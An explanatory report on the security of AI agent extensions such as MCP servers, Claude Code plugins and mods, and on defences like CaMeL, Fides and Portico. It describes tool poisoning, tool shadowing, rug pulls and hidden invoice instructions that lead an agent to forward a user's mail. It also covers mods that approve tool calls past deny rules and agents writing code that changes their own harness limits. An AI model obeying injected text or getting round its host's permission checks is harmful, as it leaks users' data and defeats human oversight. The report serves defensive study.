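Even in a container with one invoice and one spreadsheet, the extension's author has some control over what happens to those files. An extension acts through its text and its code. The text, such as tool descriptions and results, enters the model's input and can change what the model requests. The code runs as a program, with whatever access that program has. Most of a host's checks examine the model's tool calls. They may catch a bad request caused by the extension's text, but they don't cover what the extension's code does.

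### Misleading descriptions

The model relies on tool descriptions that the extension's author writes. A misleading description gives the model false information about the tool, or contains instructions that serve the author instead of the user. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

A misleading description can work even if the model never calls the tool. The host normally puts descriptions into the model's input before the first call, so one server's text can affect how the model uses another server's tools. Yang and colleagues list this as a separate attack, called tool shadowing. In the invoice task, a spreadsheet server's description could influence what the model does with the mail server, even though MCP keeps the two servers from seeing each other's messages. A permission prompt appears only after the model has read the description and produced a call.

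A plugin can give the model much more text than a tool description. Its skills, commands and agent definitions are all instructions to the model, according to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which was checked against Anthropic's documentation in November. A plugin can have one of its own agents run the main conversation, with that agent's system prompt and choice of model, unless the user has set a different agent. It can also override the user's chosen response style.

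### Tools that change after approval

A server's tools can change after a user has read their descriptions and connected to it. MCP lets a server change its tool list, which has legitimate uses, such as offering more tools after the user logs in. But a server's author could also carry out what researchers call a rug pull, by offering a harmless tool, waiting until people have approved it, and then changing its behavior or description.

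A host could catch some of these changes by saving each tool's definition when the user approves it and comparing later versions against it. An allow rule for `write_cell` contains only the tool's name, so it would presumably still match after the definition changed. Comparing definitions would miss changes to the code behind a tool, because the author of a remote server can replace that code without changing the name, description or schema.

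Plugins on the user's own machine are easier to check. Soldani advises users to record the exact commit they reviewed, which identifies one state of the code, because the author can put any version number on any code. Automatic updates can change files in the background after a user has reviewed them. Claude Code turns these updates on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and leaves them off for the community marketplace. Updates also deliver security fixes, so turning them off isn't always safer. If a plugin connects to a remote server, the server's code can still change even when the plugin stays at one version.

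### What a plugin can run

Installing a Claude Code plugin also enables it, unless its author has chosen otherwise. The user's permission rules cover the behaviour of some parts of a plugin more fully than others.

| Part of the plugin | What it does | What permission rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, commands and agent definitions | Add instructions to the model's input | The tool calls that result |
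| Local MCP server | Runs as a program and offers tools | The model's calls, but not what the server does with them |
| Programs in the `bin` folder | Become available to the model's shell commands | The commands that run them |
| Hooks | Run at set points in the host's work | Nothing |
| Background monitors | Run shell commands that the host starts by itself, for example when a session begins | Nothing |
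| Mods | Run inside the host's own process | Nothing that the mod does directly |

Suppose the user has a deny rule that keeps the model out of a folder of tax returns. A hook could still read the folder, because it runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access and doesn't make a tool call.

Users may also find it hard to see what they have installed. Anthropic warns that plugins can add MCP servers that don't appear in the project's own list. Claude Code's plugin menu shows that a plugin contains a hook but not what the hook runs. Uninstalling a plugin doesn't undo everything. Soldani recommends restarting the session to stop any programs the plugin started, and separately withdrawing any access it received to other services, such as a login to the user's mail.

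### Why a server may not know who is calling

An extension that isn't malicious can also give access to the wrong party. When the mail server searches the user's mailbox, the mail service receives the server's login but no information about which agent requested the search or why, so it can't refuse a search unrelated to invoices. If the server doesn't check who is calling it either, any program that can reach the server can use the login.

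Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this caller identity confusion. It is the confused deputy problem again, with the server as the deputy. They found that servers handle authorisation in three ways:

- Some don't check it at all.
- Many have the user log in once, store the result, and apply it to every later call, whoever makes it.
- A smaller number tie the authorisation to one caller and require a new one when somebody else calls.

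The second approach is simpler for a developer, who can't count on a model to pass on the user's identity reliably. The user logs in directly, and the server keeps the login. Huang and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in MCP itself, which lets each server's developer decide whom a stored login covers.

A study reported in March 2026 analysed the code of 6,137 servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. The researchers' software traced each tool from the incoming call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for an authorisation check along the way. Where the effect of a check was unclear from the code, the researchers ran the server and tried the call. They classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure.

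The true rate in the sample may be higher. The percentages in the breakdown by popularity imply that it covers only about 5,400 servers, and 2,846 is 53% of that. In the breakdown, 1,279 servers had no authorisation check, 242 checked once and reused the result, and 1,639 made checks while running that were incomplete or relied on shared memory. These add up to more than 2,846, so some servers must be in more than one group.

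Popular servers were no more secure. Of the 66 servers in the breakdown with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, 43 (65%) were insecure, compared with about 52% of servers with 50 stars or fewer. However, 66 is a small group.

These rates don't show how many servers an attacker could use, because the attack requires a server that the attacker can reach and that a legitimate user has already logged in to. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine and accept messages only from the host that started them, so a missing check matters much less there. Separately, Huang and colleagues found authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely in eight of 87 widely used MCP projects. That 9% is serious but far below 46.4%. In a test on 100 projects, their software also missed 8% to 10% of authorisation checks, which could make servers look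 less secure than they were.

Some of the reachable servers described in the paper logged in to Slack or Amazon's cloud service when they started and then used that login for every caller. Slack's records might not reveal misuse of such a login, because the requests would be valid and come from an authorised account. Other servers let any caller operate the browser, mouse and keyboard.

### Servers on the open internet

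A server's code doesn't show how somebody has set it up, so *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers running on the public internet in July 2026. Padilla, an independent researcher, collected candidate addresses from eleven sources, including code registries and internet scanning services, and sent each address an MCP greeting to see if it responded correctly. Over four rounds, Padilla confirmed 640 servers and ran automated security tests on 414 of them.

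Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, the usual standard for letting an application act for a user without the user's password. A server without OAuth may still require a key or token, so the third round's figure is more useful. In that round, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials. Both percentages are probably too high for internet-facing servers in general, because a server that answered the greeting with an authentication error didn't count as confirmed.

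The missing credentials matter most for powerful tools. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let users run shell commands without access controls, judging partly by the tools' names and descriptions. Anyone who can reach such a tool can use it directly, without first misleading a model.

Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities, checked them by hand and reported them to the maintainers. One server was open to SQL injection. Another would fetch any web address it received, and seemed able to reach an internal service that provides cloud credentials. Padilla inferred this from a long delay in the server's response, and didn't retrieve any credentials. The maintainer then limited the tool to a list of approved sites.

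The tests flagged 47 of the 414 servers for signs of tool poisoning, a category in which Padilla includes tools that change. Padilla describes such counts as estimates, and a flag doesn't show that an author meant harm. The test for changes compared two tool lists, taken 30 seconds apart or before and after a call, so it would miss a tool that changed a week after approval.

Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla attributes this largely to temporary deployments, such as developers' experiments and automated test runs. The turnover makes flaws harder to fix, because a server may disappear before its maintainer gets the warning, then return at another address with the same flaw. It also suggests that the sample includes many servers that no ordinary user's agent would contact.

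Padilla traces the weak authentication to MCP's history. Its designers first planned for local servers, which the operating system already shields from the network. Remote servers came later, and the easiest way to set one up leaves authentication off. Padilla recommends that development kits turn OAuth on by default, so that developers would have to choose to turn it off. The study had a single author and didn't include local servers, such as a spreadsheet server on the user's own machine.

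### Tools that are safe alone but unsafe together

A server can also be unsafe when each of its tools looks reasonable on its own. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with two tools. One writes files, and the other runs shell commands unless they contain certain dangerous words. The second tool checks the text of a command but not the contents of a file that the command runs, so a file written with the first tool can do what the second was supposed to prevent. The allow rule for Python has the same weakness.

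A developer who reviewed either tool alone could easily miss this. Software that analyses programs usually traces calls between functions, but these tools don't call each other. They connect only when the model or the user runs one after the other.

Zha and colleagues built a system called SCAN-MCP to look for such combinations:

1. A language model helps find the code behind each tool, and other software extracts the relevant parts.
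2. The model summarises what data the tool takes in and what it can affect.
3. For each pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could produce something the second would use, such as a file.
4. Fixed rules keep only chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input and end in an operation that could do harm.
5. The model drafts a demonstration of the flaw, which a person can try in an isolated virtual machine.

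The system analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools. Most of these reports are unconfirmed. The researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers, and confirmed 105 of the 130 about single tools and 19 of the 20 about chains.

The researchers also ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains without the earlier steps. The harmful effect never occurred, which is good evidence that the danger came from the combination of steps. Other analysis software did worse on the same servers. Semgrep, a widely used rule-based tool, found no chains, and only 19% of its reports were correct. A language model without the rest of the system found six of the chains.

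The 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers, and chains made up 13% of the reports in the sample but 31% overall, so the high success rate may not apply to all 8,422. SCAN-MCP also misses some real flaws. When the researchers removed its filters, they confirmed 44 more, but had to check 519 reports instead of 150. They collected the servers between April and July 2025, so some flaws may be gone, and newer servers aren't included.

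The study looked only for chains within a single server. Servers averaged about nine tools, which form 72 ordered pairs (9 × 8). A user who connects ten such servers has 90 tools and 8,010 ordered pairs, most of them between tools on different servers, whose developers may not know of each other. The invoice task, for example, combines a mail server with a spreadsheet server.

Approving calls one at a time has the same weakness as reviewing tools one at a time. A user might allow the agent to write a file and, twenty prompts later, allow a routine-looking command that runs it. Claude Code's approval classifier could in principle link the two calls. The host could also leave out either the tool that writes files or the one that runs commands, since the invoice task needs neither.

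### Who reviews plugins?

Zha and colleagues assume that the server's author is honest but has made a mistake. Users depend partly on whoever runs the store to guard against dishonest authors.

Anthropic has two general marketplaces for Claude Code plugins. The official one, which Claude Code adds automatically, contains plugins from Anthropic, its partners and other authors. Users have to add the community marketplace themselves. Anthropic's *Discover plugins* states that plugins in the community marketplace have passed automated validation and safety screening, and that the catalogue ties each one to a specific commit. According to Soldani, Claude Code refuses to install a plugin if the code at its source no longer matches that commit. This protects users well against an author who changes a plugin after the screening, but the screening itself may have missed problems.

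Anthropic says on its online plugin directory's website that listed plugins get a "basic automated review" and that those with an "Anthropic Verified" badge have had an additional review. But in the directory's README, Anthropic says of the plugins that it "cannot verify that they will work as intended or that they won't change". A listing is therefore a weaker assurance than many users might expect from a directory with Anthropic's name on it.

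Users can also add a marketplace from any public code repository, even if nobody at Anthropic has reviewed its contents. Claude Code stops other publishers from using the names of Anthropic's marketplaces. For most plugins, its validation command checks only that the files have the right format.

In early November 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that its host, Harness, had about 35,000 third-party plugins and 1.54 million daily users, counting only those who use DeepSeek's own programming interface. Roughly 60% of active users had made or installed at least one plugin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). DeepSeek has no official plugin marketplace yet but plans to open one.

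The 35,000 plugins already exist, and DeepSeek hasn't announced that it will accept them all. A Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026), adds that DeepSeek promised better security for plugins and is considering rewards for their authors, including free model use. Neither report gives details of a review process.

Users don't have to wait for the store to install plugins. In October, Harness already had an experimental feature that let them add third-party plugin lists and install from them, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026). By the time DeepSeek starts to review plugins, many users will have installed some that it has never checked. Reviewing 35,000 plugins by hand at 20 minutes each would take about 11,700 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work for one person, not counting updates. DeepSeek will probably have to automate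 most of the reviewing, as Anthropic has.

### Code that runs inside the host

Until recently, Claude Code plugins worked from outside the host. Some plugins now include mods, JavaScript or TypeScript code that Claude Code runs in its own process in response to events such as a new message from the user or a tool call from the model. Mods are on by default in current versions.

According to Soldani, a mod can read and write any file the user can, start programs, contact the network and read stored access keys. It can also read and rewrite the user's messages and the model's tool calls, submit a message as if the user had typed it, and approve a tool call before the host asks the user.

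That last ability lets a mod's author write code that takes part in the host's decision about whether a call goes ahead. The mod is still an extension, since somebody else wrote it and the user installed it, but it does the host's job for that call.

The user's own permission rules may not stop a mod. On a personal computer, a mod that handles tool approvals can approve a call to `send_mail` even if the user has a deny rule for it, or skip the prompt that an ask rule would have shown. A built-in guard normally prevents this, but it loads only if the computer has settings managed by an organisation or the user is logged in with a Team or Enterprise account. Individual users, who are less likely to have a security team to check their plugins, therefore have weaker protection by default.

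Even with the guard, permission rules don't apply to a mod's own actions. If a rule forbids the model from reading a password file, a mod can still read it. In auto mode, a call that a mod has approved normally skips the approval classifier. Mods can't alter the permission prompt, so what the user sees there still comes from Claude Code.

Mods with this much access to the host can be useful. Anthropic builds some of Claude Code's own features as mods, including a pane that shows file changes. A company could also write a mod to block calls that its general rules can't describe. The risk comes from giving the same access to an author the user doesn't know.

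Letta Code, another coding agent, also runs mods as fully trusted code in its own process, and the mods can add permission policies. Letta's *Mods* encourages users to have the agent write mods, including when they want to "alter the limitations of the harness" (harness is another word for the host). The model can then write part of the code that decides what the model may do. Claude can also write mods during a session, though administrators can stop those from loading.

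In DeepSeek's Harness, almost everything is a plugin. DeepSeek lists the model, tools, storage, sandbox and main loop among the parts that developers can replace, and a small core program loads the plugins and manages their dependencies. This makes the host very flexible, but someone other than the host's developer may have written the code that decides what the agent can do. For example, a user who replaces the sandbox with somebody else's plugin relies on that plugin's author to restrict the agent's commands.

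Claude Code users can inspect a mod before they install it. A mod can reach files, programs and the network only through a fixed set of functions, so the validation command can list the ones a mod uses. It can also list the events the mod responds to. Soldani advises looking for calls that reach files, programs or the network, and for any code that handles tool approval. A plugin that only fills in invoice totals, for example, shouldn't need to approve tool calls.

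## Can authority be arranged so that a wrong request does little harm?

A plugin that fills in invoice totals needs only enough authority to read one message and write one number. If its access stopped there, the agent could follow hidden instructions in the invoice but couldn't forward the user's mail. Several published designs build on this idea. They start from the assumption that the model will sometimes make wrong requests, and are meant to keep most of those requests from having any effect.

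These designs follow the principle of least privilege, which says that a component should have only the rights its job needs. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. One way to grant such rights is through a capability, which in the designs for agents specifies a resource, an effect and a duration, such as "write to column C of the March sheet until this task ends". A stored allow rule for `write_cell` is much broader and isn't tied to the task.

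### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide which actions to allow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the labels usually mark data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. In the invoice task, the user's request is trusted, the email is untrusted because a stranger wrote it, and the user's bank letters are secret.

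*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how labels spread. When software combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. A label can also list who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan another, only Ben and Cara may read a text made from both. A model's output keeps the restrictions on everything in its input, because nobody can tell precisely which parts influenced it.

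Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

- A call with real consequences may run only if the choice of tool and the arguments derive from trusted data.
- A call that sends data somewhere may run only if everyone who can read it there has permission to read that data.

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail. Once an ordinary agent has read the email, everything its model produces is untrusted. If it calls `send_mail`, the first rule blocks the call and the attack fails. But the rule also blocks `write_cell`, because the model produced that call after reading the same email, so the agent can't complete the task.

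The second rule alone would be less of an obstacle. The agent might still follow the hidden text, but it couldn't send the bank letters to anyone who isn't on the letters' list of readers.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the steps:

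1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted source, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a record of where it came from, and checks a policy before each call.

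For the invoice task, a simplified program might look like this:

```python
message = search_mail("invoice March")
total = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total?", message, float)
write_cell("March accounts", "C14", total)
```

The hidden text reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add a `send_mail` call, because the program is already written, and here the quarantined model can return only a number. The text could still make that number wrong. This matters little for an invoice total, since a dishonest sender could print a false total on the invoice anyway. It would matter much more if the program were extracting the account number for a payment.

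Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, plans one step at a time. If a tool result would make the planner's input less trusted, Fides stores the result under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer a question about them in a fixed format. Free text could contain new instructions, but a yes-or-no answer carries so little information that a policy might accept it even for a consequential call. For `write_cell`, a policy could require the workbook and cell to come from trusted data but accept an untrusted number as the value.

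Neither system handles every kind of task well. If a user asks the agent to do the jobs on a to-do list, the planner can't choose the right calls without information from the list. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so their design doesn't protect against an extension author who writes a misleading one.

### What strict rules cost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. With suitable rules, Fides stopped every attack. Hiding text from the planner wasn't enough by itself, since practical attacks got through when the rules were off. Using the models of early 2025 and with the rules on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1.

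*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences such as marking untrusted text, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. Later tests showed a larger drop in some cases. In September 2026, Sharma and colleagues reported that an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 completed 86.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without CaMeL and 64.9% with it. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the completion rate fell only from 77.3% to 73.2%.

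*CapLite* (2026), a November study of small models, found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens (the units of text that models process) per task, while an undefended agent used 28,000. *ToolFence* (2026) also found that CaMeL was significantly slower than lighter defences.

A banking task in AgentDojo shows how a strict rule can block useful work. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct call changes the amount to 1,200, but in Sharma and colleagues' test, CaMeL blocked it regardless of which of the two models wrote the plan, probably because the amount comes from a document that a stranger could have altered. The invoice total also comes from such a document, so a similar policy might stop the agent from entering it.

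Someone could write an exception for that sheet, but CaMeL's policies are Python functions, which few users could write or check. Progent, another defence, has a model write the policy from the user's request and revise it as results arrive. This is far more convenient, but the model may get the policy wrong. In the *CapLite* tests, Progent and two other defences that write their own rules or plans completed more tasks under attack than CaMeL did, but they let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

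The loss in completed tasks also varies greatly between tests. In Sharma and colleagues' main configuration, Progent didn't lower the share of completed tasks. In *INFUSE* (2026), which uses a different benchmark, Progent cut task success by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured and didn't clearly improve security. A simplified version of CaMeL's central rule didn't clearly help there either. That version only checked certain commands and left out most of CaMeL, so the result is weak evidence about the full system, but it suggests that developers can't expect the same protection from one part of it.

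### Why screen control is harder

A rule for `send_mail` can check the recipient, but a click's coordinates alone don't provide enough information to decide whether to allow it. An agent that uses the screen also normally looks at it before every action, which CaMeL's planner must not do.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write out the alternatives in advance, for example "if a cookie banner is visible, close it". A quarantined model then reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo.

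Foerster and colleagues report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on the OSWorld test. The figure is based on 109 tasks that, judging by the reported totals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the isolation. With the isolation, the system completed 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. A user who runs a task once should expect a success rate closer to 28%.

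The design prevents text on the screen from adding actions to the plan, but a misleading page can still cause the quarantined model to report something false, which can make the agent take the wrong branch of the plan. Foerster and colleagues tried extra checks, which didn't reliably stop this. They left out rules based on labels because a click has no fixed meaning that such a rule could check.

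### Access that outlasts its purpose

An agent may need the mailbox for only one step of the invoice task, but the mail extension's login often lasts for months. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for access that remains after the reason for it has gone, and proposes a system called Portico to remove such access from coding agents.

Portico works from a contract, a file that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what ends each temporary grant, and what is always forbidden. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and that file's tests. When it needs a second file, it requests access, and Portico issues a temporary handle because the contract allows it. Once the tests pass in a process that Portico started, Portico withdraws the handle and refuses any later attempt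 to use it. The model can't end or extend the grant by writing that the job is done.

To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs. When the agent tried to read the file again afterwards, Portico refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, the agent tried to write through an old handle, and Portico blocked all six attempts while the other version allowed them. These tests check that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse old access.

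Santos-Grueiro also measured the cost on 37 coding tasks, each run five times with Qwen3-Coder, an open model.

| Access | Tasks completed | Runs that stayed within the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed list of permitted tools and paths | 97% | 92% |
| Portico with temporary grants | 87% | 100% |
| Portico with only the starting access | 21% | 100% |

The 100% needs some caution because the same contract was used both to set the limits and to score the results. If a contract permits something it shouldn't, Portico permits it too. In another 42 runs on real software projects, Portico completed 31, while the version without withdrawal completed all 42. Some of the 11 unfinished runs failed because a contract closed access too early or gave the agent no way to get it back.

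Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write. For the invoice task, a contract could be short (read mail until the total is found, then write one cell) and reused every month. Writing one for a one-off request would be harder to justify. Withdrawing access also leaves the model's input unchanged, so a bank letter the agent has already read stays in the conversation after the mailbox is closed.

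### Admitting servers and tools

A host can also limit access before the task starts by restricting which MCP servers it uses and which of their tools the agent can call. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes such a check in Enclawed, an agent product from Metere's company.

A server publishes a small signed document that states its identity and how sensitive the data it handles may be. The host checks the signature against a list of signers that nobody can change while the host is running. It also checks that the signer has authority to vouch for that level of sensitivity. Even after admitting a server, the host keeps a closed list of that server's permitted tools and refuses any other call before it reaches the network, whatever the server advertises.

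Metere's example is Google's Gmail server. The permitted tools allow searching mail and creating a draft, among other things, but not deleting it, so the host blocks a request to delete everything. This restriction would suit the invoice task well, because an agent without a sending tool can't use that server to forward the bank letters.

Metere tested the checks by having a small language model generate attempts to get past them. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names that weren't on the list and all 14,378 forged documents. These totals are less impressive than they look because the host compares names exactly and the model didn't have a key to sign with, so any success would have meant a fault in the code. A smaller set of hand-designed tests was more useful because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which Metere then fixed.

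Google doesn't publish one of these signed documents, so the Gmail connection skips that check and relies on Enclawed's own signed connector and the tool list. The signatures will add little until more server operators adopt the format. In Enclawed's open edition, a server that fails the check only triggers a warning. Metere acknowledges that none of this stops an admitted server from misusing its permitted tools.

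A host could examine a tool's behaviour before admitting it. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. The system uses fixed rules to judge what each tool claims to do and what it does in trial runs. It classified 88% of the tools correctly. Together with the other reported score, this implies that it caught six of the eight malicious tools and blocked none of the harmless ones. With source-code analysis added, the system found more risky behaviour but also blocked more harmless tools with powerful functions.

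### A comparison of grants on MCP servers

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) compares several ways to enforce grants and defines eight requirements. One is that a person's approval can't replace a missing grant. If the user absent-mindedly approved forwarding the mail, the call would still fail because none of the task's grants covers it.

Liu built two systems that meet all eight requirements, a new runtime and a simpler gateway that shares none of the runtime's policy code. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. A setup with more ordinary controls, including approval prompts that a simulated operator always accepted, let 11 of the violations through. When the operator declined every risky request, only three got through, but the agent completed just 14 legitimate tasks. Liu wrote the violations around the eight requirements,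 so the perfect scores show that the software enforces those requirements, not that it would stop every attack. The gateway did as well as the runtime, which is still useful because companies could add such checks without adopting a new product.

Liu also ran 24 AgentDojo tasks with live models. Without controls, DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out four of the attackers' goals. With either system, it carried out none, and the controls blocked all ten of its attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol never attempted an attacker's goal, with or without controls, and neither did three other models in a follow-up. On tasks with no attack, those three succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions without controls, but in 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with the runtime. Liu had derived the grants from each task's reference solution, so the controls could reject a reasonable meeting title that differed from the one in the solution.

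A third test compared three approaches on real MCP servers. Per-call grants check each call separately. Once the agent has read something secret, a session budget restricts what it can send to any destination. Sealed references let the agent pass secret data to a permitted tool without reading it.

| Situation | Per-call grants | Session budget | Sealed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file outside the grants | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
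| Copy a secret to a permitted file that shouldn't receive it | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Send a secret the agent already knows | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

The second row could easily apply to the invoice task. If the spreadsheet tool accepted text as well as numbers, and the user shared the sheet with a supplier, the agent could copy a bank letter into it using only permitted calls. Sealed references would prevent this only if someone had labelled the letter as secret.

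These checks add negligible delay. Liu's runtime added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy, while GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 4.6 seconds to respond to each request.

### How much authority do existing defences leave open?

Sharma and colleagues argue that counting successful attacks can make a defence look more restrictive than it is. If the model ignores the hidden text, it never makes the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would have allowed it. This has become a practical problem because the standard AgentDojo attack they considered failed against their agent even without a defence.

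Their tool, Ajar, therefore tests each defence on calls that the agent never made. It generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and 9,039 of them were calls the defence should refuse. In the rent task, for example, one of these calls redirects a different payment to an attacker's account. Each unneeded call has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or other people. Leakage is the total weight of the unneeded calls that the defence allows, divided by the total weight of all unneeded calls. Suppose the unneeded calls are one such payment and three harmless reads. A defence that blocks only the payment has a leakage of 3/30, or 10%, while one that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/30, or 90%.

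They tested five defences, including Claude Code's auto mode. In these results, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies or plans, or judged the calls.

| Defence | Leakage | Needed calls it allowed | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
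| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 92.4% → 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A had nearly the same leakage, but the agent completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. A defence that blocks more useful work therefore doesn't necessarily prevent more leakage. The uncertainty ranges for the first four defences overlap, so their order in the table isn't reliable.

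Auto mode clearly allowed more than the others, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. Anthropic designed its classifier to stop dangerous or unauthorised actions, and checking a calendar unnecessarily is neither. When Sharma and colleagues counted all unneeded calls equally, auto mode allowed 54% of them, so much of what it let through was minor. They also had to test it inside Claude Code, and only on the calls that Claude Code's model agreed to make.

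CaMeL would have allowed the calls behind 16 of the benchmark's 609 attacks, the fewest of the five. Those attacks would not necessarily succeed, because CaMeL's planner never receives the hidden instructions to make those calls. Another weakness of the measure is that AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules about what a task needs.

For comparison, Sharma and colleagues scored a list that permits exactly the tools each task needs, with any arguments. Its leakage was 35.5%, worse than any of the five defences. This suggests a weakness in lists of tool names such as Metere's, which keep out a tool that deletes mail but can't distinguish the right recipient from the wrong one, or cell C14 from C15. A list that also fixed the arguments had a leakage of only 0.2% and still allowed 91% of the needed calls. Sharma and colleagues could write that list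 because AgentDojo includes the solution to each task. For the invoice, the user could name the sheet and the cell in advance, but not the total, which is in the email.
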